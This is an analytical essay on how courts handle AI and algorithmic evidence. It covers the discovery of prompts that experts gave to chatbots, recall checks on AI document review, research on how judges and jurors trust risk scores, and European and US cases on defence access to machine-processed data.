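3M tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs then called him as a witness. He admitted on the stand that ChatGPT had written most of the report, according to Irish Legal News' *US*, but he stood by his credentials. The jury found 3M 30% responsible. Plagiarism Today reports damages of $61.5 million, while Casady (2026), in *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M*, reports $62.3 million.

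There is little evidence that the prompts led to the verdict. Casady reports that the jurors told the court four times that they were deadlocked 9–3, so the prompts didn't persuade all of them. 3M is also appealing two similar decisions that found it partly responsible.

The case is better evidence of what prompts can add to cross-examination. A careful reader of the finished report might have found weak reasoning but could not have learned that its author started with the conclusion or needed help identifying the equipment. The plaintiffs learned this because ChatGPT had saved the conversations and somebody noticed an odd document.

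The federal rules shield most communications between a party's lawyers and its expert, along with drafts of the expert's report. If a lawyer had emailed the expert the same request, to show that 3M was 0% at fault, the rules would probably have kept it secret. An expert who uses a chatbot as a writing assistant might argue that its output is a protected draft. That argument is reasonable for prompts that only polish the wording, but weak where the chatbot supplied the opinion, because the prompts are then the best record of how the expert reached it.

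### The expert's sieve

A chatbot can also influence an opinion by choosing what the expert reads. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing Shell over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert is Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, whose research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, ran documents from Shell's files through OpenAI's GPT-4o on a private server. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) quotes her testimony that she used "AI as a sieve" to find documents that might be relevant to a question.

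Shell asked for the prompts, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose them. He reasoned that an expert's method is open to discovery and that narrowing down the documents was part of the method. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, notes that the ruling rested on the ordinary scope of expert discovery and did not involve privilege. CLF relied on an August 2024 agreement with Shell about expert materials, which does not mention AI. Farrish did not think the agreement was clear enough to block the request.

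District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November 2026 and added a second reason. He held that prompts that determine which documents an expert reviews are part of the basis for her opinions, so they must be disclosed with her report. On that reasoning, an expert's side has to produce them even if the opponent never asks.

CLF must comply by 18 December 2026, but it has said that it did not store the experimental prompts. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports CLF's argument that the order would compel it to disclose material that does not exist. According to eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable* (2026), Farrish had allowed CLF to answer, after a diligent search, that it has nothing more, but CLF must sign that answer and may face sanctions if it proves untrue.

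Sanctions would not bring the prompts back, but Shell can still question Oreskes and Kaurov about what they remember. Because the documents came from Shell's own files, its lawyers can also look for ones that contradict Oreskes and ask why the sieve left them out. Many opponents would lack this advantage. If the files had belonged to CLF, Shell might not have known there was anything to look for.

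### Checking an AI document review

Lawyers face a larger version of the same problem in civil discovery, where each side must search its own files for documents the other side has requested. With older AI review tools, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the program learns from those examples to rank the rest. With a language model, a lawyer writes instructions in ordinary words and the model applies them to each document. The requesting side normally sees only the documents that the other side hands over.

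The usual check is to sample what the tool rejected. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. The tool marks 10,000 as relevant, and reviewers find that it was right about 90% of them. They then read a random sample of the other 90,000 and find that 1% of the sample is relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not marked | 900 | 89,100 | 90,000 |
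| Total | 9,900 | 90,100 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that the tool found:

recall = 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 900) ≈ 91%

The requesting side should ask for all of these numbers, because the 1% figure alone can mislead. If the tool had marked only 1,000 documents as relevant, 900 of them correctly, and 1% of the 99,000 it rejected were relevant, it would have found 900 relevant documents and missed 990. Its recall would be about 48%, but the company could still truthfully report that only 1% of the rejected documents were relevant.

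Sample size also matters. If the reviewers read 500 rejected documents and found five relevant ones, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2.3%, which would put recall between about 81% and 97%. With 50 relevant documents in a sample of 5,000, the recall range would narrow to between 88% and 93%. A lawyer who reports "91% recall" from the smaller sample claims more precision than the test supports.

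Sampling also depends on what the reviewers count as relevant. Suppose a company's instructions define a relevant document as one that mentions a gas detector, but its engineers always called the device "the sniffer". If the reviewers apply the same narrow definition to the sample, they will repeat the tool's mistakes, and the recall figure will not reflect them. The figure also leaves out anything the company removed before the tool ran, such as a former manager's files. To detect either fault, an opponent needs to know the definition and which documents the company gave the tool.

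Lawyers can object, with some justification, that the instructions they wrote are work product. Instructions that name the employees and events counsel fears most would reveal a good deal of strategy, but those that merely restate the other side's request reveal very little. The Connecticut rulings in the Shell case don't settle the work-product objection, because they concerned an expert who was going to testify about her method. A judge could reasonably order a party to disclose its definition of relevance, the files it searched and its sampling results, while letting it withhold earlier drafts and notes about strategy.

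The producing side may also resist showing the rejected documents, most of which are irrelevant to the lawsuit and may contain private information. One compromise is to let only the opposing lawyers read a random sample, under a protective order. Such orders now often limit which AI tools may process the documents afterward. In March 2026 a Kansas federal court barred the parties in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* from putting any discovery material into open AI tools, partly because nobody could get it back. The court allowed secure, closed tools.

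The requesting side can check the tool's claimed recall without seeing the lawyers' instructions. Suppose it has 40 relevant emails from another source that should also be in the company's files. If the company's review produced only 30 of them, the tool found 75%, which is hard to reconcile with a claimed recall of 91%. The 40 emails may not be typical, so this would not prove that the review was inadequate, but it would give a judge a specific reason to order a larger sample or make the lawyers explain their instructions.

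## Do judges and jurors over-trust machine output, and does cross-examination correct it?

A party who finds an error in a machine's output still has to convince a judge or jury that it matters. American judges have often overruled risk scores, sometimes when they would have done better to follow them. This complicates the common worry that people in court will show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Good cross-examination is often assumed to correct that bias, but in mock trials cross-examination has done little to help jurors recognise flawed science.

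Over-trust is also hard to measure. A judge can be right to follow a score, so researchers have to show both that the output changed the decision and that it made the decision worse. This is harder for bail and sentencing, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if free.

### Judges who overrule the score

In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Judges kept the final say. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for the recommendation. These defendants were nearly identical, so any sharp difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely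 to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

The judges paid attention to the score, but they kept fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion out of custody. They were also lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and Stevenson and Doleac calculated that full compliance would have raised it by 15. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so their leniency looks more like a disagreement about punishment than a mistake about risk.

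Some of the judges' departures from the score were harder to defend. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had most influence, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. A defence lawyer who challenged only the score would miss this difference in how judges applied it.

Judges also seemed to use the tool less over time. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), again found no detectable gain in public safety. Judges who ignored the score may not have lost much, because even under ideal conditions the economists' predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

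The Virginia study had to infer the tool's effect from cut-offs and from changes over time. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives cleaner evidence. At a first bail hearing there, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. In a random half of 1,891 cases, researchers gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people on their age and criminal history and recommends one option or the other. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report the judges' decisions, from which these rates follow:

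| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

Judges agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, a difference of 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from about 2 to 10. Seeing the recommendation made them more likely to follow it, whichever outcome it favoured. But even after seeing a recommendation of cash bail, they rejected it almost half the time.

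Seeing the PSA did not make the judges' decisions detectably more accurate. The researchers could test this without knowing what each person held on bail would have done, because random assignment should have put the same proportion of future offenders in both groups. If judges with the PSA released fewer future offenders on a signature bond, they must have required cash from more of them. The PSA on its own would have made more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, so the judges were right to resist its recommendations. These are interim results from one county and one tool, and the trial could have missed a small improvement.

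Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges after studying 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them. The economists compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Because judges received cases more or less at random, the economists could use the more lenient judges' cases to estimate how people detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

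Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin toss. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the rest gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

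The estimate is good evidence that these judges trusted the algorithm too little, though it depends on extrapolating from lenient judges and on assuming that judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, as the law there required. But the judges generally made up their minds from a written report before speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and public defenders gave only perfunctory information. So the study can't show how judges treat a score after a lawyer has challenged it properly.

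Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this literature and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is no sign judges over-rely on them. They add that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. The bail study and the Dane County trial together suggest that a judge's distrust helps when a tool is harsh but does harm when it is accurate. The judge in *Loomis* may have been telling the truth when he said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS.

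### When following the machine is safer

Judges are more easily swayed by a recommendation that protects them from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the judges' decisions changed even though the risk predictions did not.

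Albright thinks the recommendation changed how much a decision could harm the judge. Virginia judges had told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends does a judge more harm than detaining someone who would not have. If a judge follows a tool's advice to release a defendant who then reoffends, some of the blame can fall on the tool.

The same fear can push judges towards detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely, just before the vote, to follow a recommendation to detain. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests barely changed.

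Officials inside an agency may defer much more. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of US immigration detention, reports that after the officers' risk tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule those who did. In Catalonia, officials who use a tool called RisCanvi to assess prisoners reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. A low rate of disagreement does not prove over-trust, since an official may have reached the same view independently. But it is hard to believe that officials who carefully checked such an imprecise tool would disagree with it so rarely.

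This matters to a defendant because officials' assessments can reach a judge in a report with a person's name on it. The judge may then take an assessment for an experienced officer's opinion when it came mostly from a machine.

### Wrong answers and second opinions

A judge can weigh a risk score alongside other facts, but a chatbot can supply a whole answer with reasons, and the person reading it may never form their own view first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, the psychologists Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people form a judgment before or after seeing the AI's output.

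In one experiment, 150 people in Spain read short criminal cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or to innocence. They also saw a rating of the defendant's guilt from what they believed was an AI system. In one of the three cases, the rating contradicted the witnesses. In that case, 66.2% of the people who gave their judgment before seeing the rating reached the answer the statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it.

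When participants could confirm or change the machine's wrong rating, only 25 of the 150 agreed with it and 58 chose the right answer, which leaves 67 who settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. The wrong rating left many people unsure about evidence that should have been clear.

Judging first did not protect people for long. After seeing the wrong rating, only 43.2% of the people who had judged first gave the correct answer, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 34.2% in the other group. A second experiment with 260 people and a 100-point scale produced a similar pattern. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not.

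A ten-point shift would not lead to a conviction in a case that clear, and a juror left unsure should acquit. It could decide a close civil case or a bail hearing, where a judge needs much less certainty. The participants were members of the public working online with an invented AI, so the size of the effect may not carry over to judges. But the experiments suggest that a judge who writes down a provisional view before opening an AI summary should still go back to the evidence when the summary differs from that view.

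People do better when they can check the machine's output quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a court rules for a company because the person it sued did not respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases, so court staff are usually the only people looking for errors. They have about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 granted judgments and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

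Sixty-six law students then reviewed such cases. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI system's verdict on each legal requirement, with the quotations and tables from the filings that supported it. The students with AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the system's mistakes, but also accepted a few that unaided students had avoided.

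The students' results varied by task. In 18 cases, the amount requested exceeded what the original complaint allowed, or there was a similar inconsistency. Students with AI caught 94% of these, while students without it caught 61%. For errors in the debtor's address, students with AI caught 63% and those without it caught 68%, a difference of one case in 19.

The law students had an advantage over the people in the Spanish experiments because each AI recommendation led them to a passage they could read. They also had up to ten minutes per case. Court staff with four minutes might click on fewer passages, and readers can't learn from quoted passages about documents the system never found. But an absent defendant in a debt case loses no adversarial testing when a court adds AI to the review, because there was none before.

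The largest experiment with sitting judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, with training in how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course. Courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year in districts with a typical share of trained judges than in districts with none. Appeals per resolved case fell slightly, although that result was statistically weak.

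The judges' prompts are better evidence of trust. In nearly 60% of them, judges asked for an explanation of law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the outcome and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges asked the assistant for things such as assessing the right decision, producing the reasoning or writing an order without much input from them. The targeted training steered judges towards editing and summarising and away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

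A steady appeal rate is reassuring about gross errors, but it is little evidence of whether judges accepted bad advice, because litigants cannot appeal against an influence they don't know about, and many cannot afford to appeal at all. The experiment used volunteers and did not compare their rulings with correct answers. It does show that some judges hand over part of the decision when the tool is available. American judges report doing so rarely, but in a survey about their own habits, whereas the Pakistani figures come from logs.

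### What cross-examination teaches jurors

Unlike judges who read a score in private, jurors hear the other side's questions. When the US Supreme Court relaxed the test for scientific evidence in *Daubert*, it relied on cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions to expose weak science that judges let in. Psychologists have tested these safeguards by giving mock jurors trials in which some of the scientific evidence is deliberately flawed.

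A useful challenge should reduce jurors' trust in flawed evidence without reducing their trust in sound evidence. These invented figures for the share of jurors who believe an expert illustrate why a fall in belief is not enough to show that a challenge works.

| | Sound study | Flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 70% | 68% |
| Challenge that teaches jurors about the flaw | 70% | 40% |
| Challenge that makes jurors doubt every expert | 50% | 48% |

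The lawyer in the bottom row has won some votes but has not helped the jury tell good evidence from bad.

According to the American psychologist Margaret Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, jurors without help fail to notice confounds (other factors that could explain a result) and bias introduced by the experimenter. Cross-examination does not seem to make them better at noticing these flaws. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* reports that people without proper instruction did not realise that small samples are more likely to mislead. Mock jurors did sometimes recognise a missing control group, and Kovera notes that people who enjoy hard thinking were better at this.

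Lawyers are also poor at identifying flawed research, and they cannot cross-examine a witness about a flaw they have not noticed. They cannot rely on judges to keep bad science out either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* describes an experiment in which the quality of a study made no difference to whether judges would admit it. In another experiment, judges were likely to admit an expert's intelligence test whether or not it was reliable.

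The flaws in AI evidence are often ones that jurors miss. A vendor may have tested an older version of its program, used too few samples, or used only clean recordings when the police recording was noisy. Each is a good reason to doubt the reported error rate. But a juror who doesn't understand why 20 samples are worse than 2,000 will not learn much from hearing a witness admit that the vendor used only 20.

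### Opposing experts and warnings

An opposing expert can explain what a lawyer's questions only hint at. Levett and Kovera, in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, gave mock jurors a written trial in which the defence called an expert whose methods were either sound or flawed. The prosecution called nobody, an ordinary expert, or one who specifically criticised the defence expert's methods. Hearing an opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony but no more sensitive to the flaws, which is the pattern in the bottom row of the table.

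That is less harmful to an accused person than it sounds, because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and general doubt about a DNA program may be enough for an acquittal. But in this experiment the scepticism was about the defence's evidence, including sound evidence. An accused person whose best evidence comes from a machine, such as a result that excludes them from a DNA mixture, could lose the benefit of it because the prosecution called a witness who disputed it.

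Instructions from the judge cost less than hiring an expert. In the 2026 experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI system. The participants were members of the public doing a simulated medical task, so the result offers only moderate support for warning jurors. A standard warning would also have the main weakness of Wisconsin's COMPAS cautions, which is that they stay the same no matter how accurate the score is.

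### What mock trials leave out

Many mock jurors are students, and mock verdicts have no real consequences. Some mock jurors read a transcript instead of watching witnesses, and the researchers write both the questions and the answers. Samples can also be very small. The Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) describes a study of 55 college students, half of whom heard cross-examination of two experts who differed in quality. A study that size has a good chance of detecting only a huge effect, such as a rise from 50% to about 85% in verdicts for one side, so failure to find a benefit would mean very little. Other studies recruit more realistic participants. *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations* (Scurich and Thompson, 2019) tested people at a county courthouse on whether a forensic expert's exposure to biasing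 information should count against the evidence.

The experiments on opposing experts and research methods also involved people presenting human research, so we can't tell from them whether jurors would trust a program more than a psychologist because it seems neutral, or less because it cannot explain itself. The Cybercheck evidence reportedly swayed Adarus Black's jurors, but we can't tell from his case either, because they never heard a challenge to its method.

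Mock trials that study jury verdicts also cannot capture the effects of cross-examination before trial, which may be the most important, or on appeal. A laboratory that expects hard questions may keep better records, and a prosecutor may drop a weak expert. An admission under oath also gives an appeal court evidence to consider, however the jury weighed it.

### Does losing cross-examination cost much?

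How much cross-examination helps probably depends on what evidence the lawyer has. A lawyer who can only ask whether the software has been peer reviewed is making an abstract point about method, which mock jurors tend to miss, so the accused loses little if that question can't be asked. A lawyer who can show that the same DNA program gave wildly different ratios for one plastic bag, or that 3M's engineer asked ChatGPT to clear the company, has a contradiction that people can understand without scientific training.

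Jurors may handle such contradictions better, but this is an inference, because the studies of research methods did not test it. The debt-collection experiment gives it some support, because people caught most of a machine's errors when they could compare its answer with a passage in front of them. The Houston jury's struggle to agree, even after hearing about the engineer's prompts, is a reason for caution.

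Access to the system, its settings and its source material therefore seems more useful than the right to question a witness about them, although the two work best together. An expert may be more useful before the trial than during it. The expert can privately rerun the program, look for a discrepancy and tell the lawyer which question to ask. If the discrepancy is large enough, the prosecutor may withdraw the evidence. On the stand, the same expert could seem like just one of two experts who disagree.

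In the mid-Atlantic city, even a defence lawyer with full access to the algorithm and an expert on call would usually have arrived at the bail hearing after the judge had decided. The defence there would gain more from a chance to comment on the risk report before the judge read it than from any amount of cross-examination afterwards.

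## Does AI widen or narrow the gap between the parties?

AI can help a party that has too much to read, which is often the defence. It helps much less when a party needs to know how the other side's machine reached its result, because the other side or its supplier holds that information. European courts have dealt with both problems in cases about large collections of seized data. Those cases involved search software and databases rather than AI, but a defendant facing AI evidence would rely on the same principles.

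### Equality of arms and mass data

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 6 guarantees a fair trial. The Court asks whether the proceedings as a whole were fair, which includes equality of arms. It does not retry the case or decide which evidence national judges should admit. Prosecutors must disclose the important evidence they hold, whether it helps or hurts the accused. They may withhold some to protect national security or another person's rights, but only if this is strictly necessary and the trial court makes up for the difficulty it causes the defence.

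In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), four business executives complained about their trial over a share deal at Kaupþing, a bank that collapsed in 2008. As the European Court of Human Rights described it, Iceland's special prosecutor had collected about 20 million emails and much other data. Investigators searched the data with the program Clearwell and tagged the documents it found. They reviewed the tagged documents, put the ones that looked relevant into an investigation file, and gave the trial court about 6,300 pages. The defence could read the investigation file but could not search anything outside it.

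The Strasbourg judges saw little unfairness in the data that nobody had looked through, because the prosecutors did not know what it contained either. They were more troubled by the tagged documents, which prosecutors had reviewed, discarding some, without involving the defence or a judge. The Court thought the defence should in principle have been able to search the tagged documents for helpful evidence, and should have a say in what counts as relevant when prosecutors sift a large collection.

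Even so, the Court found no violation on this point. The executives had never formally asked an Icelandic court for access or a new search, and had not specified what they hoped to find. Judge Pavli dissented in part in *Case of Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland*, stressing that any restriction on the defence had to be strictly necessary.

Expecting a formal request is reasonable, because making one takes little effort and gives a judge the chance to decide. The demand for specifics is harder to meet, because a lawyer who cannot search the data can seldom say what a search would find. The executives cited another Icelandic case, where they said the defence had disproved a claim about an unsecured loan only after getting permission to search certain emails. The government replied that the defence in that case had asked for particular email accounts.

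The Court's reasoning about unread data would also be weaker if police used AI. A program that scores or summarises every file gives prosecutors some knowledge of the whole collection, so they could no longer claim to know as little about it as the defence. Under *Einarsson*, a defence lawyer in such a case should ask early, and in writing, for a say in the program's instructions and for a search of the files it flagged but the police discarded.

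The next case, decided the same year, was about time and money. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Rook v. Germany* (2019), the applicant was a senior manager at an electronics retailer whom prosecutors had charged with taking bribes. Police put only a tiny part of what they had collected into the paper case file:

| Material | Collected | Put in the paper file |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic files | about 14 million | about 1,100 |
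| Phone calls | about 44,970 | transcripts of 28 |

Rook's lawyer could listen to the calls at a police office. Police had loaded the electronic files into a forensic program, and the first copy they gave him would open only with software costing €4,031.72. The trial court refused to pay for the software, reasoning that Rook, who had three lawyers, could afford a licence. On 4 September 2012 the lawyer received a copy that free software could read. The court convicted Rook 108 days later, on 21 December. To review all of the roughly 14 million files in that time, the lawyer would have had to get through about 130,000 a day.

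The Strasbourg judges unanimously found no violation. According to BayRVR's *Right to disclosure of evidence under modern data circumstances* (2019), they held that the defence had had sufficient access and time. The German courts had pointed out that the lawyer could have examined the files at the police offices much earlier, and that the other two lawyers had never asked to see the recordings. But no one could read 130,000 files a day, so this access was useful only to a defence team that could search the files well.

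### When the state keeps the raw data

Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a former teacher, never received the raw data behind his conviction. Turkish courts convicted him of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, which is how they classified the movement led by the cleric Fethullah Gülen. The decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Türkiye's intelligence service had obtained data from the app's server, identified users from it, and concluded that only members of the organisation used the app.

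In 2023 the Grand Chamber, the most senior panel of the European Court of Human Rights, found by 16 votes to 1 that Yalçınkaya's right to a fair trial had been breached, according to the Court's *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). The judges did not doubt that he had used ByLock. Phone-company records showed his phone connecting to the app's server, and an expert had confirmed the match.

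The European Court of Human Rights was concerned about how the Turkish courts inferred membership of the organisation from use of the app. Yalçınkaya had pointed out that anyone could download ByLock from public app stores for about two years. The intelligence service's own report recorded more than 100,000 downloads from Google's store and at least 500,000 from other sites, compared with 215,092 users on the server. The service thought these figures were compatible, since people may download an app more than once. But the Court found that the Turkish courts had accepted the service's conclusion without examining it thoroughly.

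The Turkish courts had also ignored Yalçınkaya's requests for the raw data and for an independent examination of it, as well as his objection that the service had issued inconsistent lists of users. The appeal court asked for the content of his messages but ruled before it arrived.

The Strasbourg judges accepted that there might have been good reasons to withhold the raw data, and they did not say that he had a right to it. But they held that when the defence cannot test evidence directly, national courts must give its integrity and reliability "the most searching scrutiny". Those courts must also explain any refusal to share the data and address the defence's main objections.

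This helps a defendant accused on the basis of a secret program, because each refusal of access requires more of the judge. It also separates the accuracy of a machine's output from the conclusion prosecutors draw from it. But the protection is mainly procedural. A judge who gives careful reasons for refusing the data and answers each objection may satisfy Article 6 even if the defence still has no data to run its own tests on.

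Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reports that the Court later found the same breach in the cases of 239 other people whom Turkish courts had convicted over ByLock.

### Messages from hacked phones

Similar disputes now arise across Europe over EncroChat and Sky ECC, two encrypted phone networks that police broke into. French investigators collected the EncroChat data and shared it with other countries. A judicial chronology, *EncroChat*, notes that they did this without suspecting any particular user. A court in another country usually sees only messages that foreign investigators have extracted, decrypted and sorted.

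In a 2024 case on EncroChat evidence (C-670/22), the EU Court of Justice, which interprets EU law and is separate from the Strasbourg court, held that a national criminal court must disregard such evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. This goes further than Strasbourg's approach, because it tells the trial judge what to do with the evidence. But the court did not fully define what effective comment requires. A defendant who has the messages can deny writing them, but he may need the original data to show that some are missing or that police attributed them to the wrong person.

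Lawyers disagree about how often the defence gets enough data. The campaign group Fair Trials has published the views of Justus Reisinger, a defence lawyer who complains that lawyers receive spreadsheets of messages without the raw data or a record of who handled it. According to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, France's highest criminal court asked the EU Court of Justice in September 2025 whether the defence has sufficient safeguards when another country uses French data but gives no access to the raw data.

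At least one trial court has treated the gap as decisive. VICE's *The encrypted phone bust that was meant to end drug crime* reports that judges in Valencia, Spain, acquitted every defendant in a major cocaine case because the defence could not get the raw Sky ECC data. The messages were the only evidence apart from the cocaine.

The Strasbourg court may return to the subject in *Raal and Reudolph v. Estonia*. Fair Trials' *Gert Raal Margus Reudolph v. Estonia Joint Written Intervention* (2026) argues that the defence in such cases gets "a finished evidential product" and no way to check whether it is complete, unaltered and correctly attributed, which it calls a structural inequality of arms. Fair Trials is an interested party, but its description would also fit much AI evidence, which reaches the defence as a result without the steps behind it.

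### What American public defenders run into

The right to test evidence does little for a defendant whose lawyer has no time to use it. In the United States, public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. One national study found that almost three-quarters of county-based defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 misdemeanours or 150 felonies per lawyer each year. Some defenders in New Orleans once had so many cases that they could spend only about seven minutes on each client.

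Jin and Salehi (2024) collected these figures in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*. Between December 2022 and August 2023, they also interviewed 17 people about challenging forensic software. Thirteen were public defenders, and the others were two technologists, a scientist and a technology-law expert who worked with public defenders. The interviews covered facial recognition, gunshot detection and the DNA programs that produce likelihood ratios.

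Some defenders had not known that police or laboratories had used software in their clients' cases. Several believed that police deliberately hid facial recognition searches. In DNA cases, a lawyer who knew what to look for could sometimes tell from the report. A sentence comparing how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses suggests that a program interpreted the sample, while a simple statement of a DNA profile's rarity usually does not.

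When defenders did know, the records they needed sometimes did not exist. One interviewee asked a company for its bug reports and learned there were none. Another described police who kept only a screenshot of the first eight faces from a facial recognition search that returned about 200, so no disclosure order could recover the other results, even if the culprit was among them.

Asking for a new test could also hurt the defence. Interviewees said laboratories tended to run DNA software only on the prosecution's hypothesis, such as that the defendant and two unknown people had contributed to a mixture. A defence lawyer might want to know how the result would change if one of the unknown people was the defendant's brother. But some laboratories told prosecutors about such requests and asked their permission before running the test, which gave prosecutors time to fix the weakness in their case.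 Prosecutors don't face a comparable risk when they order tests from the same laboratory.

Experts could have run these tests privately, but they were hard to find. Many of the people who understood the software worked for its maker or for the government, and the few independent ones had too much work. In one place, experts had to wait until the end of a case for the court to pay them. A defender whose office had its own experts said the difference this made was "night and day". One company's confidentiality agreement, read strictly, would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent.

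Defenders complained that when a judge was about to allow real scrutiny of software evidence, prosecutors or the company sometimes withdrew it, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. Defenders accepted these deals because they owed their current client the best result, but the next client's lawyer then had to start the challenge again.

Withdrawals could also make software look more reliable in court rulings than it is. Suppose prosecutors use a program in 100 cases and it makes a serious error in ten of them. If they withdraw the evidence in eight of those ten, judges rule on the program's evidence in 92 cases, two of which contain a serious error. A judge who later reads those rulings would think the program fails about 2% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

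Jin and Salehi's interviews can't show how common these problems are, because the researchers recruited partly through a mailing list for criminal defence lawyers and did not interview prosecutors, judges, laboratory staff or software developers. The defenders also described judges as too trusting of technology, although judges at bail hearings often overrule risk scores. Both may be true, because a judge may feel qualified to predict how a defendant will behave but not to question a DNA laboratory.

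### Proof in private hands

Other litigants besides public defenders also struggle to get evidence about software. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied civil and criminal disputes and found that in many of them, the person asking for access must show why it is needed, but the facts that would show this are inside the system. They call this the "privatization of proof", meaning that a private party controls the evidence and can demand a justification that nobody outside can give. They found 24 proceedings over the source code of TrueAllele, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

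A company or agency can also avoid disclosure by arguing that the software did not make the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), an applicant challenged an immigration refusal that involved Chinook, a tool that displays applicants' details to officers and offers standard reasons for refusing them. The government called it a mere interface. The court considered the officer's working notes and a risk indicator irrelevant, so it did not order the government to produce them. Officials had also been deleting the tool's spreadsheets every day. The applicant's lawyer could not investigate whether the condensed display had shaped the officer's decision.

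The same argument backfired on UnitedHealth, an American insurer. Patients' families accused it of using a program called nH Predict to cut off post-hospital care. The company answered that the program only guided physicians. But its policies promised that physicians would make these decisions, so the families could argue that it had broken a contract, and that claim went ahead. A person refused a visa normally has no such written promise to rely on.

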